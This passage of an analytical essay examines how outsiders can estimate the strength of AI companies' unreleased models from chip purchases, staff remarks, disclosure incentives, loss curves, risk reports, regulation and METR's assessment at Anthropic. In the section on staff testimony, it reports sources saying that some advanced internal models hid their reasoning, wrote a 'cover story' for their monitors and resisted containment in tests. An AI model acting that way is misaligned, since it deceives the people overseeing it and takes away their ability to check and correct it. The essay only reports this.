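This reasoning fails if the company can find chips elsewhere. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter came from hardware someone else had already built, so nobody watching for new Anthropic buildings would have predicted it.

### Why more chips may not mean a better model

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's overall capability as the product of its training compute and the "compute multipliers" that researchers find, which are methods that get the same result from fewer operations. If a company doubles its training compute and also finds methods that are three times as efficient, its model will be as good as one trained with six times the compute under the old methods, but an outsider counting chips will see only the doubling. This underestimate may be growing, since Anthropic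 wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

Training compute can be a weak guide to a model's capability. OpenAI used to increase it about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Yet GPT-5 set a company record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which GPT-4.5 never did, so an analyst who ranked the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order.

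Reinforcement learning makes the hardware harder to interpret. OpenAI's reasoning models owe much of their ability to training after pretraining, and most of that work consists of generating answers, which chips also do when serving customers. Generating answers is also becoming more efficient, and Bogaart and colleagues note that the gains can be much larger than raw chip speed suggests. A company might therefore serve the same customers with fewer chips and move the rest to training, without buying more.

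A company behind the leaders may also need less hardware than they did. Denain and Wu explain that it can copy what worked, skip many of the experiments and distil a stronger model. MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research over a year, less than 3% of OpenAI's figure for 2024. Anthropic says MiniMax also extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Denain and Wu are cautious about this explanation, because Z.ai's spending pattern doesn't fit it and they have data for only three companies.

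A strong model sometimes follows a large purchase. Anthropic rented its expensive extra capacity between July and September 2026, and on 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2, which set an ECI record of 174, 8 points above Fable 5.1. An analyst who had raised the estimate for Anthropic because of its spending would have been right. However, it is unclear whether the extra chips trained Fable 5.2, because Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the same quarter and it also needed many more chips to serve its customers.

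Meta had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not far behind Anthropic, and the uncertainty intervals for the two companies overlap heavily. The best public models of November 2026 came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta may have a much better model internally, but its hardware isn't evidence of one, because Meta would have the same hardware if its methods were simply worse than theirs.

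SpaceX also expanded its data centres rapidly, but it began renting out part of the capacity to competitors. Forlini reports that between May and October 2026 Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of this capacity through 2029. Someone following the construction might have expected a leading model from SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI.

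## What staff and executives say, and whether companies hide or exaggerate

Employees and executives have used the internal models, so outsiders could learn more from one honest, precise remark by them than from a year of satellite images. But most remarks are vague, and people at the same company contradict one another.

### Conflicting testimony

In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Fortune that the models in the company's labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free. The Decoder took this to mean that no major leap was imminent. Three months later OpenAI released o1-mini, which scores 7.5 points above the company's previous best on the ECI, or more than a year of progress at the pace at the time. When Murati spoke, OpenAI had been working on the reasoning method behind o1-mini for at least seven months. She may have meant only finished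 models, but anyone who relied on her remark to predict that autumn's releases would have greatly underestimated them.

A similar claim circulated in 2025 in a forum thread titled *OpenAI staff member verifies that general users can access nearly cutting-edge AI*. One commenter concluded that any internal lead was only weeks or months. The thread doesn't include the employee's name, exact words or a date, so the claim is little better than a rumour.

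In August 2025, days after launching GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had better models but not enough computing capacity to offer them (Fortune, 2025). He may have been thinking of the olympiad model, which Alexander Wei had said in July would stay internal for several months, in a post quoted by Willison.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made a claim that was easier to check. In early December 2025, shortly after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, he said on a podcast that OpenAI had internal models that performed as well and would release them soon. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI denied the launch was a direct result of the "code red" Altman had declared over Google's model. That denial fits Chen's account that OpenAI already had the models.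 OpenAI also said GPT-5.2 beat every existing model by a substantial margin. On the ECI, its Pro version led Gemini 3 Pro by 2 points, which is equivalent to less than two months of progress.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | What outsiders could see later |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Mira Murati, OpenAI | Internal models are not far ahead of free ones | OpenAI's record rose by 7.5 points in September |
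| 2025 | Unnamed OpenAI employee | The public has nearly the newest models | Impossible to check without a date |
| July 2025 | Alexander Wei, OpenAI | No release at olympiad level for several months | A public model showed comparable ability eight months later |
| August 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | OpenAI has better models than GPT-5 | OpenAI's record rose by 0.3 points by October and 5.1 by December |
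| December 2025 | Mark Chen, OpenAI | Internal models match Gemini 3 | GPT-5.2 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro that month |
| November 2026 | More than two dozen sources | Anthropic and OpenAI have far more powerful unreleased models | Nothing yet |

The last claim comes from Mills's Axios report of 24 November 2026. Her sources said recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had shocked researchers, and that the companies had struggled to contain or control the models in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

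An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company confirmed or disputed that its internal models were far more powerful.

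Mills gives no benchmark score, model name or date when staff first used the model, so "far more powerful" is as hard to convert into index points as the wording of the leaked Mythos draft was. She does give an upper limit, writing that the internal models do not yet surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

The number of sources makes it more likely that insiders really are worried, but 25 people who have used the same two or three models don't provide 25 independent assessments. Some may also have been describing models that have since gone on sale. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only 15 days before the article, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before it, so Mills must have started her interviews before those releases.

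The 2025 employee's remark and the 2026 report can both be true. Anthropic and OpenAI began delaying models in the months between them because of the danger those models posed. The remark was also about time, while the report was about capability, and the same lag means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. Someone who works on ChatGPT may also be thinking of the next product, while a researcher may be thinking of an experimental model the company will never sell.

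Altman's remark is harder to reconcile with the employee's, because both were about OpenAI in the same year. Both can be true if the better models were only slightly better. OpenAI's released models improved only modestly that autumn, which fits this explanation, though the company may have kept its best models internal.

### What the speakers stand to gain

Altman made his remark at a dinner for reporters, which Platformer described as damage control after GPT-5's rocky launch. He had an obvious reason to mention better models when the new one had disappointed people. He also said at the dinner that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, and a chip shortage that keeps good models off the market is a strong argument for that investment. The remark could still be true, but he had reason to make it even if the unreleased models were only slightly better.

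Recruiting also encourages companies to boast, because AI researchers want to work with the best models. People interviewed by Field and colleagues mentioned a "culture of boasting about capabilities" as one reason companies might find it hard to keep their progress secret.

The prospect of regulation can lead a speaker to downplay or emphasise how advanced a company's internal models are. If they are barely ahead of public ones, governments have less reason to inspect them. In a passage Willison quotes, Murati presented the small gap as a benefit to the public, because people could get used to AI gradually and prepare for more advanced systems. A company that wants stricter rules for the whole industry gains more by emphasising how powerful its models are.

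Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to market Mythos Preview. Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* quotes him calling "fear-based marketing" an effective way to justify keeping control of AI in a few trusted hands. Altman had a motive to criticize Anthropic, a competitor, because OpenAI had no public model that could match Mythos Preview. Four months later, OpenAI restricted its own work on Astra because of the same kind of hacking ability.

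Employees have more personal reasons to speak or stay silent. Some stay silent because they are loyal to their colleagues or own shares that would lose value after a scandal. The essayist Gwern wrote that OpenAI polices its staff for leaks and, as of July 2025, still had the power to bar former employees from ever selling their shares. An employee who thinks the models are dangerous may talk anyway.

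This affects which employees reporters hear from. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are alarmed by its internal models. If 10% of the alarmed employees talk to a reporter but only 1% of the others do, the reporter hears from 10 alarmed employees and 9 others. More than half the sources are alarmed, although only a tenth of the staff are. Mills's report is therefore good evidence that a substantial group of insiders is worried, but poor evidence of how common the worry is.

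### Cheap and costly statements

Some statements would harm the speaker no more if they were false than if they were true. The clearest examples are claims to have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people. In December 2024, OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi wrote that the company had already achieved AGI and that this was "even more clear" with o1. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They’ve “Already Achieved AGI”*, notes his large caveat that OpenAI's AI was not better than every human at every task.

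Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September 2026 that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and that it "might be about" GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Astra's first ECI score was about 23 points above o1's. If "AGI" fits both models, the term is useless to outsiders estimating the capability of an unreleased one.

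OpenAI also said at the launch that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Texas site, in its largest training run so far. This statement is much more useful to an analyst, who can compare it with the site's power supply and construction dates.

Rumours based on the mood of a company's staff have a poor record. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported speculation that OpenAI had secretly developed AI that could improve itself. Gwern had suggested that this might explain why its employees sounded so euphoric online. Altman had written that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI, but he then told fans to lower their expectations, and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown complained about "vague AI hype". OpenAI did have a better model, o3, which it released in April and which scored 4.4 points higher than o1. Over the next six months, OpenAI's best score rose by only another 3.2 points.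 The employees may have been right to be excited about o3, but the theory of runaway progress was wrong.

Internal documents are somewhat better evidence, because their writers don't expect the public to read them. But a manager writing to staff wants to raise morale. In a leaked memo reported by The Decoder, the OpenAI executive Denise Dresser promised that the unreleased model "Spud" would make all the company's core products "significantly better". If Spud became GPT-5.5, it raised OpenAI's record by about 3 points, close to the usual improvement. Her mention of early customer feedback was more informative, because it meant people outside OpenAI were already using the model.

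Misleading claims are riskier for a company in a prospectus, because under American securities law investors can sue if the document contains a false statement about something important or leaves out something they needed to know. The threat of lawsuits, rather than a regulator's review, makes the document credible. Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that no regulator has passed judgement on its accuracy.

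But the threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to list even remote dangers, because a company that has warned of a disaster is better protected if it happens. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An outsider can't conclude from this that Anthropic has an especially dangerous model.

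In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the filing plays down the danger. He says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, tries to sound like a normal company and understates its willingness to pay for safety. Both accounts of the prospectus can be right, because Anthropic had to satisfy lawyers, who want every risk listed, and investors, who don't want to be frightened. The business plan is more informative than the warnings. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not get AI to improve AI. That suggests the company takes this work seriously, but it doesn't show how well its current models do it.

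A company's warning that a model is too dangerous to release is more credible when withholding the model means giving up revenue. OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, citing the danger of misuse, and let only a few news outlets try a demonstration. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs but often descended into gibberish when asked for more (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it lost almost nothing by waiting. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview in 2026 deserved more weight because the company gave up sales to customers who were already paying for weaker models. However, the model was expensive to run and Anthropic might not have had enough chips to sell it widely, so it may have given up less than it appeared to.

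A result that anyone can check, such as a computer-verified proof, is the strongest kind of statement, because a company without the proof can't publish it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has an internal model far ahead in mathematics. If 90% of companies with such a model would boast about it, and 60% of those without one would boast anyway, a boast raises the estimate only to 39%. If 20% of companies with such a model would publish a new proof of a famous conjecture, and only 1% of those without one could, a proof raises the estimate to 90%.

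### The argument that silence means weakness

If strong companies can prove their strength, outsiders might conclude that silent companies are weak. Two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, developed this argument in separate papers in 1981. They were thinking of sellers who know the quality of their goods better than buyers do. Applied to AI companies, it needs these premises:

1. The company knows how good its best model is.
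2. It can prove this to outsiders, and it can't fake the proof.
3. The proof costs it nothing.
4. It wants outsiders to think its model is as strong as possible.
5. Outsiders know that it has a model to prove something about, and they draw the right conclusion if it doesn't.

Suppose five companies have internal models that score 160, 165, 170, 175 and 180 on the ECI. Outsiders know these five scores but not which company has which. If every company stays silent, outsiders' best guess for each is the average, 170.

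The company with 180 gains 10 points of reputation by proving its score. The average of the other four is now 167.5, so the company with 175 gains by proving its score too. That lowers the average of the remaining three to 165, so the company with 170 does the same. The company with 165 then has to prove its score to avoid being grouped with the weakest. Economists call this process unravelling, and it lets outsiders conclude that the only silent company has 160.

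In practice, AI companies stay silent about very strong models, so an argument that infers weakness from silence can be valid and still reach the wrong conclusion. In Buck's example of o1, an outsider who took OpenAI's silence as a sign of weakness would have been wrong about the most important advance of the period.

### Why strong companies stay silent

A company that proves its model's strength usually helps its competitors, who learn that a problem can be solved and can move their own researchers onto it. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, about four months after OpenAI launched o1-preview, although OpenAI had hidden the model's full reasoning. Letting outsiders use a model would prove more than publishing a score, but would also let them distil it. In six of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, participants said that companies would restrict access because of worries about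 abilities spreading.

Even a small drawback to proving a score can stop the unravelling. Suppose proving a score is as bad for each of the five companies as losing 6 points of reputation. The companies with 180 and 175 still gain by proving theirs. The company with 170 doesn't, because proving its score would leave it with a net 164, while staying silent gives it 165, the average that outsiders assume for the three silent companies. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish 160 from 170. If the drawback rises to 12 points, even the strongest company does better by staying silent, and outsiders learn nothing.

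A company may also not want outsiders to know how strong its model is. A reputation for strength attracts customers and investors, but it can attract government attention too. One employee of a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that if a lab kept a model capable of AI research to itself, "the US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them". Few people would expect a raid, but new rules, demands for inspection or a delay to its next training run would be reason enough for a company to stay silent.

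Some strengths are also hard to prove without giving outsiders access. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but there is no similar check for good judgement about which experiment to run. A company can publish benchmark scores, but outsiders may suspect that it chose the flattering ones or that the model had trained on the questions.

A company may not yet know what its own model can do. Anthropic's staff were already using an early version of Mythos Preview when tests revealed the extent of its hacking abilities. A company that hasn't finished testing stays silent regardless of how strong its model is, and one with bad results can stay silent too and appear to be still testing. The economist Ronald Dye analyzed this situation in 1985.

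Suppose five more companies join the example. Their models also average 170, but none of the five has finished testing. Proving a score is free again. The companies with 180, 175 and 170 prove their scores, but those with 165 and 160 can now stay silent and pass for untested. The seven silent companies average about 168, which is higher than either weak company's own score. Outsiders can no longer identify the weakest company from its silence.

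Outsiders sometimes don't know that a model exists. The AI researcher Freedman took part in a programme that gave researchers access to GPT-4 before its release. She thinks it had only five to ten participants, and they had to sign an agreement not to reveal that the programme existed. Her impression was that OpenAI wanted to keep GPT-4's existence secret. Outsiders who didn't know about GPT-4 could not have inferred anything from OpenAI's silence about its test results.

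### When silence is informative

The argument works best for a model a company has already launched. Suppose the company published its last three models' scores on a well-known benchmark, and its rivals publish theirs, but the launch page for its newest model leaves the score out. The model is already public, the test is cheap to run, and customers can soon run it themselves, so the company gains little by keeping a good score secret.

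If companies publish 95% of good scores and 40% of bad ones, they are 12 times as likely to omit a bad score as a good one. An analyst who started with even odds should think there is about an 8% chance that an omitted score is good. A company may have an innocent reason for leaving out a score, but it can easily explain that. Anthropic, for example, left out a test because it had found many of the test's pictures in its training data.

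Suppose a company with a strong unlaunched model publishes a result from it in 10% of months, and a company with a weak one does so in 5%. If an analyst starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a company's model is strong, a month of silence lowers that only to about 49%. Silence is stronger evidence if the company has always announced results early and a competitor has just announced an impressive one. OpenAI has often published mathematical results before launching the model behind them, so a long silence after the Riemann proof would be some evidence that it had nothing comparable in mathematics. It would be much weaker evidence about hacking, where OpenAI has good reasons to say nothing.

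### The missile gap

The opposite mistake is to greatly overestimate a secretive competitor. The best-known example is the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead of the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles.

The fear began when the Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957 and used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then encouraged people to believe that he had many of these missiles. In November 1959 he said that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year.

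American intelligence agencies regularly produced joint estimates of the Soviet force:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

The last estimate relied on photographs from Corona, a secret American satellite programme that first returned film in August 1960. By that count, the February 1960 forecast was 6 to 20 times too high. Historians now think the Soviet Union had about four ICBMs deployed, while the United States had dozens. By the time of that last estimate, John F. Kennedy had won the presidency after campaigning partly on the missile gap.

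Khrushchev's boasts were only one reason American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force. Their 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could build, because they couldn't see what it had built. Spy planes had found no deployed missiles outside the test site, but they had photographed only part of the country, so the lack of sightings was weak evidence that there were none. An AI analyst also mistakes capacity for output by counting a company's chips and assuming that it has trained the largest model they allow.

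The estimators also had their own interests. The US Air Force, which wanted money for bombers and missiles, gave higher figures than the Army and Navy. Even in September 1961, its intelligence chief dissented from the joint estimate and put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers. Similarly, an AI company that wants more chips or looser rules gains by overestimating its rivals.

Khrushchev could boast about his missiles for years because nobody could try them, but an AI company that boasts about its next product usually has to release it within months, and customers then find out how good it is. Outsiders could test Chen's claim about matching Gemini 3 in less than two weeks. Boasts about models that a company never intends to sell are closer to Khrushchev's.

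Khrushchev also had a consistent reason to exaggerate, so an American analyst could have discounted everything he said. An AI company may overstate its models' abilities to investors and understate them to regulators in the same week, so discounting both statements would make the estimate based on what it told regulators less accurate.

Missiles are easy to count in a good photograph. Satellite images can now show how many cooling units a data centre has, but not what the models inside can do. An outsider would have to test the models or see the companies' own results to settle whether Mills's sources are right.

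## What company reports and outside inspections reveal

On 4 December 2026, ten days after Mills's article, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), charted the progress of its models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes three points at the end of the charts, marked as internal models from August, September and November. Anthropic hasn't released any of them. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

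Anthropic therefore had a lead in early December that the public couldn't see, and Mills's sources were right about that much. Outsiders can't convert this lead directly into ECI points because the two indexes use different benchmarks.

### How well a model predicts text

Kaplan also published the models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

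loss = average of −ln(*p*)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 60%, the loss would be 0.51, so lower is better. Companies sometimes quote perplexity instead, which is e^loss, or 2 for the first model.

AI companies had treated these figures as secret until OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's on 22 November. His chart covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, including an unreleased one from November. Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, but he conceded that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

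*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two joined lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The rise in OpenAI's ECI scores sped up much less. Even the steepest line through its recent record scores rises by 20 points a year, compared with 14 for the whole period since September 2024.

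Loss and capability can come apart because loss doesn't register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives these approximate losses for OpenAI's older models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 with no visible change in loss. An analyst who had obtained OpenAI's loss figures in August 2024 would have missed o1, as would one who extended the trend through the company's released models. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3, even though its advantage in loss was equal to more than a year of progress at OpenAI's old rate.

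A company can also change its loss by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not the values, as oaoage notes. A rival can tell from Kaplan's chart whether Anthropic's pretraining is improving faster than before, but not whether it is better than OpenAI's.

The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less, according to 机器之心. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025, the company could have done about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of peak speed. Anyone who assumed that Anthropic trained the largest models its chips allowed would have overestimated the training compute of most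 of these models at least 37-fold. McCandlish's figure covers only released models, so the November model may have taken much more.

### System cards and risk reports

A system card normally comes out with the model it describes, so the public learns about internal use only after some of it has happened. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview gave the date staff got access to the model, but OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra didn't. The cards occasionally include information about the company's other work. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic, in its September card for Claude Opus 5.5, estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5.

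Risk reports aren't tied to model launches. Anthropic published its second, a 186-page document covering February to July, on 14 August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how it covers unreleased models, and most of what outsiders know about Model 2 comes from the report.

The report's information ends on 15 July, so it was a month old when the report was published. If the next report comes out after another six months, that information will be seven months old by then. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in less than half that time.

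The choice of comparison matters in a risk report too. Model 2 scored 12.5 percentage points above Mythos 5 on the test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. But the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, according to thezvi, which is higher than Mythos 5 and 8 points below Model 2.

Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in these reports. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that came out after the model's release, and such evidence doesn't exist for a model that stays internal.

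In September Anthropic also began publishing figures about its own operations. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing capacity.

### What the law makes companies disclose

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and update it at least once a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, explains that the framework must cover models used extensively inside the company as well as public ones. But a framework describes a company's procedures, so readers learn little from it about any particular model.

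Developers send summaries of their risk assessments of internal models to California's Office of Emergency Services. They do this every quarter by default but can choose another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Legislators had considered making the assessments public, but an amendment listed in a California State Assembly analysis removed them from the disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. Another amendment cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

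Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state and say whether they involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. From January 2027 the state will publish a yearly report on these incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Readers might therefore learn that an incident involved an internal model, but not which company's model it was.

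The European Union's AI Act is less clear about internal models. Most of its duties for developers of general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. Its preamble also exempts models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers can argue either way about whether a model that writes most of the code for the next chatbot is essential to a product. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice send reports on their most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office. The code asks them to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce a risk.

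### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A high-access assessment, in which a company opens internal models or data to an outside evaluator, can reveal much more. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models in a pilot of this kind, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The most detailed assessment since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

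Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the increase was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

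Anthropic gave METR measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute figures, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR did learn the date one of them became available to most employees. It could use that date in place of a release date for a model that never goes on sale, and put the model on the same trend line as the public ones.

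METR compared progress since October 2025 with the rate before then:

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row depends largely on assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, which affect the spacing of the scale. For example, if an index rises by 10 points one year and 19 the next, the ratio is 1.9. But if the scale spaces the hardest benchmarks too far apart, so that a recent point represents only three-quarters as much progress as an older one, the second year's gain equals about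 14 older points and the ratio is 1.4. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted METR's data about equally well.

METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The overall judgement of about 2 applies to well-specified tasks and also draws on evidence other than benchmarks. Most of the team held this view. AP (2026) reported simply that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

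### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

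Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also need chips for their experiments, which are separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI doubles the researchers' effective labour and the company also doubles their chips, progress doubles:

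2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 1.46 × 1.37 = 2

The extra chips then account for almost half the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share at Anthropic is below 50%.

Staff gave a far higher figure for their own work, saying in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it doesn't contradict a doubling of the company's overall progress. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on this project, reasons that if training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding those methods, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. Her calculation assumes that experiment compute didn't also speed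 up, which Tadepalli disputes.

Whether AI or chips caused the faster progress affects how long it is likely to last, but not the estimate of today's unseen margin.

### Evidence that readers can't see

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Cotra, the missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting most of the speed-up to AI. Mowshowitz says it also includes METR's analysis of what might slow progress.

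A competitor could tell from benchmark scores that Anthropic was improving quickly, but would have wanted the removed evidence because it might show how to do the same. McCandlish acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

METR was allowed to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Anthropic had more power over an October review of another part of the August risk report. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

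### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also read the private version of the August risk report, which makes it possible to check Anthropic's public wording. Anthropic wrote in the published version that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated this on the day of publication. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator.

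The public wording, which put the speed-up below 2, was accurate because the figure was 1.97, but nobody can measure a speed-up like this to within 2%. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider who knew only that the figure was below 2 might reasonably have guessed 1.5. If the old rate was 1 index point a month, a speed-up of 1.5 means 18 points a year, and one of 1.97 means almost 24.

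Anthropic's safety rules also use a factor of 2. They set a threshold that the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An analyst should allow for the possibility that a company that says it is below its own threshold is only just below it.

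### Doubts that access doesn't remove

METR's access helped answer questions that outsiders had been guessing about. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise progressed at its old rate. The scores of newer internal models made a lasting change in that rate more plausible. They also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in a system card for one of Anthropic's small Haiku models, to about 1.9.

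That increase of 0.2 is small next to the range of 1.1 to 2.9 that METR got by analysing the same scores in different ways. Much of the uncertainty about Anthropic's progress therefore has causes other than secrecy. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's models now do so well on its best task-based tests of research ability that the tests no longer distinguish them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the results may not carry over to messier work.

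Still, even an uncertain inside assessment can correct outsiders' expectations. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one. After the assessment, several forecasters predicted earlier dates for advanced AI than they had before.

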